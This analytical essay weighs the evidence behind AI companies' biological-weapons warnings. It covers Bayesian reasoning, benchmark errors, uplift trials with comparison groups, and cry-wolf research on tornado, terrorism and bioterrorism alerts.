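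By Bayes' rule, such an endorsement should move a sceptic very little. Suppose a reviewer who already fears AI-assisted weapons would endorse the report 95% of the time if the cases were weapons work and 85% of the time if they weren't. A listener who thought weapons work was 14% likely should then raise that estimate only to about 15%. If a known sceptic would endorse the report 60% of the time in the first situation and 10% in the second, the sceptic's endorsement should raise the same listener's estimate to about 49%. These percentages are invented, but they suggest that Anthropic would gain more from showing its evidence to one respected doubter than to several people who already agree with it.

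AI companies can also be hard to convince. SFist's *Scientists say AI bots gave them advice on creating biological weapons* (2026) also reported that Anthropic was among the companies that dismissed the scientists' chatbot transcripts in April 2026. Five months later, Anthropic asked the public to take five cases seriously without publishing the conversations.

### A biologist checks a public benchmark

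Biologists have a particular reason to want evidence, because they bear much of the burden of precautions such as Fable 5's broad biology filter. In a June 2026 guest essay on the Cremieux blog, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist argued that anyone who says a technology is dangerous enough to need strong regulation must prove it.

The biologist couldn't inspect Anthropic's biosecurity tests. The company's model report gave the tests' names and results, but not the input data, the exact settings or the model's answers. The biologist conceded that "for all I know, they could be perfectly fine". Because a company that does careful public work may be careful in its secret work too, the biologist looked for indirect evidence in BioMysteryBench, a set of biology problems that Anthropic had released two months earlier.

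The biologist reported finding several errors within an hour:

- One question asks which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes belong to mice.
- Another asks which sample contains a certain bacterium, and the biologist found no trace of it in the sample that the answer key gives.
- A third asks for the full name of a species, but the official database lists the supposed answer as something narrower than a species.

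The evidence was weaker for two other questions. OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding tool, had given answers that differed from the answer key, and the biologist admitted that some of the criticisms might be mistaken.

Readers have reasons to be wary of the essay as well. The biologist who wrote it is anonymous, and its sponsor, Mechanize, builds training environments for AI companies and probably benefits from rapid progress. The essay also quotes two Mechanize essays with approval. But anyone can look up the mouse genes and obtain the benchmark after a short application. Readers can therefore check the specific complaints without trusting the biologist, who could not check Anthropic's secret tests in the same way.

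Even if every complaint is correct, flaws in the public benchmark are only limited evidence about the secret tests. Anthropic may take more care over tests that determine whether it can release a model, and it later named outside firms that had helped build some of them. Errors in an answer key also tend to lower a model's score, because correct answers get marked wrong. Similar errors in the secret tests could therefore make a model look less dangerous than it is. The benchmark's flaws are a good reason to trust Anthropic's results less, but they don't show that the company exaggerates the danger.

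The biologist claimed that nobody had made a coherent empirical case that current models enable mass murder more than other technologies do, but overlooked the trials of written weapons plans that Anthropic described in 2025. A sceptic could fairly call those trials weak, but they are evidence, and the essay would have been stronger if the biologist had addressed them.

A discounted warning can also justify some precautions. Someone who puts the chance of a threat at 14% should accept any measure whose burden is less than 14% of the loss it would prevent if the threat is real. Checking orders for synthetic DNA might easily pass that test. Blocking nearly all biology questions imposes a much larger burden, mostly on researchers, who will naturally ask for better evidence than the company that chose the filter would.

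### Amodei's testimony and the response in Congress

Legislators have often been more willing to believe such claims. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), submitted to a Senate subcommittee for a hearing on 25 July, Anthropic's chief executive described a six-month study with biosecurity experts. It examined whether AI could supply the harder steps of causing biological harm, which require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. Models at the time could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei expected that within two to three years there would be a substantial risk of models supplying all the missing pieces, unless developers added safeguards.

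Amodei told the senators that he was giving the findings "at a very coarse level of detail". He was clearly justified in leaving out the steps, but he also didn't say how many experts or questions were involved, how often the model succeeded, or how people did without a model. He wrote that Anthropic had briefed government officials and private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting". He didn't identify them or say whether any had been sceptical beforehand, so their reaction has the same weakness as the later endorsements by Weber and Monarez.

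Amodei offered a more detailed private briefing to any interested senator. This is a sensible way to share hazardous evidence with decision-makers. But few senators can judge a biology experiment, and they would hear only the company's side. A convinced senator would then have to ask voters to trust a conclusion they couldn't check.

The public version was enough to alarm members of both parties, according to The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). The article quoted Amodei as saying AI tools "can fill in some of these steps", but omitted the words "incompletely and unreliably" from his written statement. It also reported that he thought AI could not yet help build a biological weapon.

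Senators who distrusted the companies didn't necessarily doubt the danger. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes Josh Hawley, a Republican, warning that massive companies could become "a total law unto themselves". He also urged the Senate to stop talking and act. Someone who distrusts a company may still believe it when it describes its own product as dangerous, because the admission seems to go against its interests, though the company may have commercial motives for making it.

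Officials outside the hearing soon accepted the warning too. Matsakis reported that by early November the White House had issued an executive order that included guardrails against using AI to engineer dangerous biological materials, and Vice President Kamala Harris had warned of AI-designed weapons that could endanger millions of people. These officials may have seen better evidence in private briefings, so their response doesn't prove that they believed too easily. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70% thought AI meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. Because the question combined the present with a forecast, the result doesn't show how many thought the risk had already grown.

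Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to Anthropic's five cases by saying the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". His statement treats the cases as more certain than Anthropic did. He and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligent AI the week before, so the cases probably gave him a new argument for a position he already held. His complaint that the safeguards are voluntary doesn't depend on whether the scientists were making weapons. Tom Inglesby, another critic of the horsepox paper, made the same complaint but credited Anthropic for catching and publishing the cases.

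Congress has done much less than its members' statements might suggest. McPhillips wrote in September 2026 that Congress had so far been unwilling to rein in the technology. Some legislators may privately discount the warnings, while others may believe them but object to the cost of regulation or to the particular bill. Politicians risk very little by expressing alarm in public, so their statements are weak evidence of how much they believe the warnings.

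## Does secrecy reward alarm over evidence?

Some critics do more than discount the warnings. They charge that secrecy rewards people for raising the alarm whether or not they have good evidence. The charge has three parts, and each predicts something outsiders can look for:

- People can announce a frightening finding without proving it, because listeners accept that the proof may be dangerous. Alarming results should then come with fewer details than reassuring ones, and the missing details should include harmless ones, such as the number of participants.
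- Nobody can refute a claim that nobody can check. Alarming claims should then outlive the evidence against them, and do badly when someone tests them in public.
- The speaker gains attention, funding, convenient regulation or a reputation for powerful products. Speakers should then publicise danger more readily than safety, and avoid acting on their own warnings when that would cost them money.

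This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose 20 teams independently test an AI model that doesn't help its users, and each team has a 5% chance of finding a statistically significant benefit by chance. The probability that at least one team finds a benefit is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If that team announces its result but withholds the study design, and the others think they have nothing to announce, the public hears only the false alarm.

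### An audit of one policy paper

A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong made the strongest early version of the charge in late 2023. The writer examined a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The paper argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release for anyone to download and modify, and gave biological weapons as one reason. The writer followed every citation on that subject they could find to check the underlying evidence.

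Several led to Anthropic. The company had said that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than the internet alone would, and that the effect was small but likely to grow within two or three years. It had not published its data or the size of the effect. The writer accepted this as some evidence, but not as a sound basis for a law.

Many of the remaining citations led to a 2023 experiment by Soice and colleagues. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* describes how three groups of three or four students without scientific training used chatbots to see how far the models would help them plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but no group used only the internet for comparison. Other policy documents cited the same experiment, so what looked like a body of research was largely one small study.

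The writer proposed two principles for judging such evidence. The substitution principle requires evidence that a model supplies information people can't easily get elsewhere. The blocker principle requires evidence that lacking this information is a significant part of what stops attackers. Nuclear weapons fail the blocker principle because the physics is in textbooks and the main obstacle is getting enriched uranium.

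An attacker has to get past every obstacle, so the chances of getting past each one multiply. The writer's example of the blocker principle overlooks this by assuming that if knowledge makes up 0.1% of the difficulty, a model could remove only 0.1%. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of working out what to do and a 1 in 1,000 chance of managing everything else. The overall chance is 1 in 10,000. If a model raises the first figure to 50%, the overall chance rises fivefold, to 1 in 2,000. A sceptic could accurately say that the chance is still small, and an alarmed expert could accurately say that it has risen fivefold, so they could sound as if they disagreed.

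The writer's most damaging point was that almost none of the sources in this chain of citations could have produced a reassuring answer. Without a comparison group, an experiment can show that students learned something worrying from a chatbot, but not that they would have learned it anyway. Only Anthropic's data might have shown that, and nobody outside the company could see them. But secrecy explains only part of the problem, because Soice and colleagues had published their design and other authors still cited the result without mentioning its main weakness.

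The writer also noticed that Open Philanthropy had supported many of the organisations involved, and suggested that either the missing comparison was an honest oversight or the funder had got the "science" it wanted. A commenter replied that Open Philanthropy had also funded research arguing that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk. Others pointed out that the GovAI paper explicitly did not claim that existing models were too risky. The writer conceded that the audit should have paid more attention to this distinction, but thought the paper moved between distant dangers and policies to adopt soon.

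### The experimenters' reply

SecureBio researchers and their colleagues published a second experiment while the writer was finishing the audit. Participants tried to learn how to obtain a pandemic virus, using the ordinary version of a downloadable model and a version without safeguards. Like the first experiment, this one had no group that used only the internet.

One of the experimenters replied publicly to the audit, writing that a comparison with Google would have "substantially increased the methodological rigor" and that the team had considered one but decided against it. The experimenter also agreed that the paper did not show that the open models of the time significantly increased the risk.

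The experimenter still defended the warning about future models, arguing that a chatbot does more than repeat textbooks because, like a cheap expert, it can explain an experiment and answer follow-up questions. The experimenter also asked whether sceptics would bet that AI would have almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years, and said that those who wouldn't needed to explain why weapons were different.

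The audit's author objected that most questions a novice would put to such a tutor are innocent, so a developer that took the argument seriously would have to block nearly all laboratory questions. Anthropic did something similar in 2026, when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

Present evidence can't refute a claim about future models, but the claim still makes a prediction. If the experimenter was right, later trials with proper comparison groups should find that models help. Amodei's 2023 forecast that models might supply all the missing steps within two to three years was harder to test because it assumed that nobody added safeguards. If no attack follows, defenders of the forecast can say that safeguards prevented one.

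### Trials with published designs

RAND added the missing comparison in its 2024 study. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a model. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64), which means that if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. With so few teams, RAND could easily have missed a moderate effect, and its models dated from the summer of 2023. But the result did not support strong claims about the models of that period.

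In the summer of 2025, Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They registered their main measure in advance and randomly assigned 153 novices, 77 to use the internet plus leading models and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the novices had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks resembling the steps of building a virus, using harmless materials. The models' safety filters were off, so refusals by those filters can't explain the result.

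Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from models cutting novices' chances of success by about three-quarters to models more than doubling them.

The AI group did better on other measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They had planned for far more people to finish, and at the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling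 of the odds of success.

Specialists had expected a larger effect. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecast success rates on the core tasks were 12% with the internet and 27% with AI. This is consistent with the charge that alarm had exceeded the evidence, but the forecasters also overestimated the internet group's success, and Hong and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate effects in social science too.

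The trial kept participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, so other researchers could question what its results meant. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used these records to re-examine a task in which people had to choose and join pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 29 used the right pieces with the right method in their final attempt, and 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). Many of the others may have failed because the models advised them badly, and the 2026 models no longer made several of those mistakes.

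SecureBio, which has long warned about this risk, produced the analysis with RAND. The analysis also can't show that the 27 people who used the wrong pieces would have managed the rest. But the argument rests on counts that a sceptic can dispute. A related claim by Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) is harder to settle. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, they write that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only foundational laboratory skills. This directly answers the blocker principle, but a critic can't test it fully without knowing which route they mean, and they were right to leave that out.

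The clearest evidence that AI helps novices comes from tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten people from fields such as English and philosophy on written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds on programming tasks. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

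The blog post Thinking A.I.des' *Novice Uplift?* points out that the multiple describes a rise from about 5% correct to 17%. That gain of 12 percentage points still left most answers wrong, but it is the kind of result the experimenter's 2023 argument predicted.

Experts may also benefit from AI. In a planning exercise described in Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, according to a later review of such trials. The difference was significant, but no plan was fully workable.

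Gupta and colleagues at Amazon ran the largest planning study, with 527 non-experts across the four types of weapon. Some planned with an unreleased model, some with a search engine, and some with a search engine first and the model the next day. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant, covered at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised them.

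The biology tests showed no material uplift, although specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of cases. The radiological tests did show material uplift. Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters before wider release, then reported that the model no longer crossed the threshold. The decision rule is strict. In chemistry, the model improved the practical side of revised plans, but this did not count. Because Amazon published the rule, readers who think it too strict can say so.

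These results don't necessarily conflict. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against directly comparing estimates from written tests, computer analysis and laboratory work. It recommends measuring five things separately: finding information, planning, troubleshooting, carrying out the work and recovering from failure. On present evidence, models clearly help people with written and computer-based tasks, but the benefit to a novice in the laboratory is uncertain and was probably modest in 2025.

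In public tests, the warnings have therefore done better than the charge predicts but worse than their authors expected. Even without secrecy, they are hard to refute conclusively, because models change faster than researchers can run trials. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time its results appeared the following February. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial every six months and says the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled staff rather than of money.

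The trials show how much researchers can publish safely. Hong and colleagues disclosed their sample, success criteria, statistical methods and many of their mistakes. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks and authorised publication. Amazon described what its graders scored, such as accuracy and completeness, without publishing the plans.

### Are alarming results less well documented?

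No systematic count appears to exist. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* comes closest, with a comparison of four early studies. The first four rows below are taken from that comparison. The remaining rows cover later studies described above, plus one on a model called Beam.

| Study | Reported result | Participants | Group without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | Potential for uplift | 9–12 | No |
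| Anthropic, Claude 3, 2024 | Minor uplift | Not stated | Yes |
| RAND, 2024 | No significant uplift | 45 | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2024 | No significant uplift | 100 | Yes |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Fourfold gain in accuracy | 57 | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues | No significant uplift on core tasks | 153 | Yes |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, 2026 | Significant uplift for experts | 33 | Yes |
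| Gupta and colleagues | None in biology; some in radiological tests | 527 | Yes |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | No material uplift | 20 | No |

Among the first four studies, the two with more alarming results were less well documented, which fits the charge that secrecy rewards alarm over evidence. The later studies don't follow this pattern. Those with positive results included comparison groups and gave their numbers, and the recent study with the weakest design had a reassuring result. Nine studies are too few to settle the matter, and the table leaves out results that companies never published, which may have been withheld because they were too alarming or too uninteresting.

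Authors who reach reassuring conclusions also withhold details and overstate findings. RAND did not name the models it tested. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, whose lead author works for the research arm of the AI company Cohere, says in a table caption that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase in risk. But the table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

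The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which ten novices used Beam and ten others used Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Each had five hours to plan on paper how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and one participant's result was far from the rest. Beam's developer wrote that "we can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift".

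That doesn't follow. Everyone in the trial had a model, so it could not show whether either model was better than none. With ten people in each group, it could also reliably detect only a very large difference between the models, about 1.3 standard deviations. With a difference that large, the average user of one model would do better than about 90% of the other group. The trial could reasonably inform the narrower question of whether releasing Beam would add much to what people could already do with Kimi K3. Readers can notice the mistake only because the developer published details of the trial instead of just announcing that tests found no uplift.

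### What the warnings cost the companies

Alarm plausibly brings rewards. Anthropic's five biology cases received national news coverage, including CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), and warning that a model is dangerous also advertises what it can do. But these companies have not behaved quite as they would if they wanted only to frighten people.

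AI companies publish findings that make their products look less dangerous. Transformer reported that when Google and Anthropic had specialists test Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic also admitted that it had a limited understanding of who might carry out an attack and what they would need, partly because of restrictions on information. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, helped fund Active Site's trial and had a representative on the board that authorised publication, which suggests that its members did not want only alarming results.

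Companies also adopt safeguards that can hurt their business. Filters that block biology questions annoy paying customers, and Gounder notes that no American law required Anthropic to build the one that caught the chikungunya requests. When Claude refused, that group took its request to another model with weaker safeguards, so a competitor may have gained the business.

The size of this burden is uncertain. On the tasks in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tests, some models refused at least half the attempts, others at least 90%, and some all of them. These tasks were chosen for their relevance to biosecurity, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary biologist meets a refusal. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) proposes measuring the burden on legitimate users separately from the material that safeguards block, but its measurements come from benchmarks and can't establish how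 much the safeguards reduce the risk of an attack.

A costly filter is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, but it may also protect a company from lawsuits or help it win cautious customers. If governments made such filters compulsory, developers of downloadable models would find it hardest to comply, because users can remove the safeguards. Anthropic's practice has also been looser than its policy, since its filters failed to run on 133 million contractor chats. The filter suggests that Anthropic believes its warning, but a critic still needs the test results to judge whether that belief is justified.

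### Reassurance about Mythos 5.1

Ho and Berg observed that developers also have a reason to find too little danger, because a worrying result brings extra safety work. Anthropic's September 2026 decision on Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how secrecy can protect a reassuring conclusion. The company concluded that the model could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon.

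The outside reviewers who examined this decision on LessWrong agreed with it on the public evidence, but found that it depended heavily on the judgement of a few specialists, possibly fewer than ten in all and only three for chemical weapons. If half of all qualified specialists would have judged the model dangerous, three chosen at random would all miss the danger one time in eight, and ten would all miss it about one time in a thousand. Anthropic could publish the number of specialists and how much they disagreed without describing any weapon.

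Judging by the reviewers' prices, the people may have had far more resources than the model in the test that compared them. The model had a budget of a million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), worth about $50. The people had two to three hours, which the reviewers valued at $150 to $250 an hour, or six to fifteen times the model's budget in total. Adding the cost of the model's computer chips would narrow the gap. The reviewers wanted Anthropic to raise the budget or show how the score changed as it grew. If the score kept climbing, the published figure would understate what a determined user could get.

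Because there was no outside assessment, the reviewers recommended the approach SecureBio had taken with an earlier Anthropic risk report, in which an assessor sees the private data, asks follow-up questions and publishes a conclusion. Readers had to trust Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 had failed because it lacked the ability, not because the testers had failed to bring it out.

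## Do repeated warnings wear out their audience?

A speaker who gains attention by raising the alarm may lose it if people respond less after false alarms, which is called the cry-wolf effect. People may also respond less after many warnings, even if all of them were correct, which is called warning fatigue. The best evidence on both effects comes from fields such as weather forecasting, where people soon find out whether a warning was correct.

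### Tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. About 74% of warnings over a five-year period were false by that measure, according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015).

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes did more harm in places with more false alarms. They analysed casualties from 1986 to 2004, using a statistical model to allow for other differences between tornadoes. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher. False alarms became less common nationally over the period, and they estimated that this reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

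These are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning. Trainor and colleagues asked people within a month of each storm what they had done. A county's false-alarm rate helped predict whether residents took protective action, but it did not predict how common residents thought false alarms were. If residents hadn't noticed the difference in rates, it probably didn't change their behaviour, so something else about those counties may be responsible. People also disagreed about what a false alarm was.

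Other researchers found no effect on behaviour. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) studied residents of the southeastern United States and found that neither the actual false-alarm rate in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. The result for the number of warnings counts against fatigue as well as the cry-wolf effect. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely notice more false alarms. Trainor and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, reported that much of the research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had also found no cry-wolf effect.

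### An experiment with icy roads

In a laboratory, researchers can control how many false alarms people receive. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had students decide whether to salt a town's roads on 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 of the student's budget, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computerised aid advised the students, and the chance of freezing at which it recommended salting differed between groups.

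| Aid recommends salting at | Recommendations | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance or more | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Compliance compares the decisions of students who received advice with those of students who received none, and a score of 1 means the advice made no difference. Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, but students followed the advice most at the two middle settings. The most cautious aid gave too many false alarms, and the least cautious one missed most of the freezing nights. Even at the best setting, 20%, the aid was wrong in 64% of its recommendations. Sensible warnings about catastrophes can also be wrong more often than they are right.

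InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports a real but moderate cry-wolf effect. Reducing false alarms from 64% to 60% did not significantly change compliance or decision quality. Telling students the probability of freezing worked better. It raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and improved decisions among those whose aid used the 20% setting. Someone told that the chance of freezing is 25% has less reason to feel misled when the night stays warm.

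The students were playing a game for small cash prizes and learned the result of each decision at once, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would react to decades of warnings about a rare disaster. But it does suggest that a warning keeps more of its credibility after a non-event if the speaker gives a probability. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) similarly advises agencies that transparency can reduce scepticism. A developer that says only that it "cannot rule out" a danger gives listeners no number to compare with what happens later.

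### Colour-coded terrorism alerts

A closer comparison is the American government's colour-coded system for terrorism alerts, introduced in March 2002. Its five levels ran from green (low) to red (severe). Shapiro and Cohen (2007), in *Color Bind*, found that the national level never fell below yellow in the first five years. The government raised it to orange eight times, at least once for only part of the economy, and none of those alerts ended because the authorities broke up a terrorist cell.

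In polls from 2003, 73% of people could name the current alert level and 57% thought the system provided useful information, but only 9% had changed their daily routines because of it. Shapiro and Cohen also give evidence, which they call anecdotal, that local officials responded less over time. The police in Phoenix, Arizona, put officers on 12-hour shifts for the first orange alert but took no such measures for later ones. Utah raised its own alert level the first time and then stopped doing so.

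Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but there are others. Alerts were expensive for local governments and rarely specified the threat or its location, so even a police chief who fully believed one might not know what to do. Many people also suspected political motives. By August 2004, 40% of the public thought the government raised the level at least partly for political reasons, and research had found that President Bush's approval rating rose by nearly three points after major terrorism warnings. Heritage Foundation's *National Terrorism Threat Level* attributes the public's desensitisation to the constant yellow and orange alerts, but the polls can't separate that effect from those of cost, vagueness and distrust.

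Not everyone considered the system a failure. Dana Blanton reported a Fox News poll from its early years in which 48% of Americans believed the alerts had prevented an attack and 49% thought most people ignored them.

In 2009 an official task force, whose main conclusions Security Debrief published, found that the colour-coded alert system worked reasonably well for government agencies and companies but that the public was at best indifferent to it. The task force recommended telling people after each alert what had happened to the threat, and ending alerts after 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping them. Either measure would have given the public some way to judge past alerts. The government later replaced the colours with a new system, which had issued no alerts by May 2015, according to Grossman (2015) in *The Problem of Warning*.

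### Why biological warnings are hard to score

Shapiro and Cohen point out that the public can see whether a storm arrives, but if a terrorism alert succeeds, there may be nothing to see, so people can't tell whether the alert was accurate. Warnings about biological weapons have the same problem. When Anthropic's filters blocked requests in the chikungunya case, they may have hindered a weapons project or only inconvenienced some scientists. Outsiders can't count the case as either a success or a false alarm.

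Many biological warnings also lack a date. If someone says that AI could help a terrorist start a pandemic, a year without an attack doesn't prove them wrong, but trust might still erode gradually. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the chance of a major attack is 3% a year or practically zero. The probability of ten years without an attack is about 74% on the first view and about 100% on the second. After ten such years, the listener's belief in the first view should fall from 50% to about 42%, and after 30 years to about 29%.

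The credibility of repeated warnings might not erode at all. The quiet years before 2023 are weak evidence about the danger from a model released in 2026, so each new model gives the speaker a fair reason to restart the count. Listeners who lose trust as quiet years accumulate are reasoning as they do when they discount a warning they can't check, except that here the evidence arrives slowly and the claim keeps changing. A listener who doesn't do this calculation may get bored, or may never think of the warning as a prediction that could fail.

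### A forecast with a deadline

In December 2008 the US Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism issued a warning about bioterrorism that people could later check. Congress had asked its nine members, led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, to assess the danger of terrorists using weapons of mass destruction. They wrote in *World at Risk* (2008) that such an attack was "more likely than not" somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency". They thought terrorists were more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one.

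The forecast attracted more attention than the recommendations, and criticism began at once. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* complained that the commissioners had interviewed many experts but never explained how they reached their estimate. It also cited earlier forecasts by one commissioner, Graham Allison. In 1995 he wrote that, without determined action, there was every reason to expect nuclear terrorism against American targets before the decade ended. In 2004 he judged a nuclear attack on America more likely than not in the following decade, and two years later he repeated the judgement, still giving a period of ten years.

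Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* reports that another commissioner, Henry Sokolski, criticised the forecast for depending on a government estimate that could count a single letter bomb killing one or a few people as an attack. Most readers probably imagined something much worse. Graham had pointed out a few weeks earlier that even the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, cost billions of dollars. Jane Harman, a Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on terrorism, said it was time to "retire the fear card".

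In January 2010 the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) repeated its forecast, including the deadline, and called it a "unanimous threat assessment". A group of scientists replied in *Biological Threats* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2010) that the commission exaggerated the threat. In a press release, *Scientists Urge Balanced Approach in Response to Government Report* (Common Dreams, 2010), the group argued for public health services that could deal with any infectious disease.

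A few days after the deadline, Al Mauroni, who directed the US Air Force Counterproliferation Center, wrote in *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism* (2014) that no terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction had occurred anywhere in the world. He found only anthrax hoaxes and a few abortive attempts to use the poison ricin. He set aside the FBI's definition of such weapons, which includes explosives and would have let an ordinary bomb fulfill the forecast.

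The event did not happen by any definition close to what readers would have understood, but this is weaker evidence against the commissioners than it seems. Suppose "more likely than not" meant 55%, while a sceptic put the chance at 5%. The probability of five years without the event was then 45% if the commissioners were right and 95% if the sceptic was. Someone who had found both equally credible should afterwards put the chance that the commissioners were right at 32%. One failed forecast of this kind should therefore reduce a speaker's credibility but not eliminate it. Allison's earlier forecasts make the record worse. The one from 1995 was a separate failure, but those from 2004 and 2006 count for less because they covered some of the same years as the commission's and probably rested on similar reasoning.

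Because the warning included the word "unless", the commissioners could also say that governments acted in time. Mauroni doubted that government policy deserved the credit. He thought the campaign against al-Qaeda might have disrupted terrorists' plans, or that terrorists might never have been very interested in such weapons or capable of using them. Nobody can rerun those five years to find out which explanation is right. Amodei's 2023 forecast about AI is hard to score for the same reason.

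Few people may have noticed that the prediction failed. The Cato Institute counted hundreds of news reports that led with it. When nothing happened, Mauroni remarked that a non-event isn't usually news. A cry-wolf effect requires an audience that remembers the earlier warning, and newspapers do little to remind people of warnings that proved wrong.

### Decades of bioterrorism alarms

Milton Leitenberg, the sceptic who blamed Western alarm for al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons, began his 2009 essay with a 1961 prediction that, "barring a miracle", nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological warfare would devastate the United States by 1980. He also quoted Senator Bill Frist, who said in 2005 that a biological attack was inevitable within ten years, but no attack on the scale Frist feared followed.

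Leitenberg's most useful example is a set of official American estimates. Officials said that four countries had offensive biological weapons programmes in 1972, ten in 1989 and 13 in July 2001. By 2008 the government's estimate had fallen to about six, and its descriptions of several countries had become much less definite. Leitenberg concluded that the true number between the early 1970s and 1989 might have been only four or five. If he is right, officials raised a false alarm for years, then revised the figures without a deadline passing or any single event exposing the error.

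Leitenberg went further in an earlier report, quoted in Carnegie Endowment (2006), accusing people of having "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" the risk. His examples are good evidence of exaggeration but don't establish that it was deliberate, since people can sincerely overestimate a danger. He also chose the examples to support his argument. Some people who warned about biological attacks in the 1990s could cite the anthrax letters of 2001 as support, although the FBI concluded that the culprit was an American government scientist, not the kind of terrorist group most warnings described.

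American spending on biological defence suggests that repeated warnings did not wear out officials at first. Leitenberg, who complained that the warnings worked too well, cited figures from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation showing that the government had authorised $57 billion for biological defence since the anthrax letters. Five years later, Mauroni argued that such warnings no longer brought resources or attention. "It's not 2001 anymore," he wrote, and he wanted officials to stop claiming that "the threat is real" and that an attack would come within five years.

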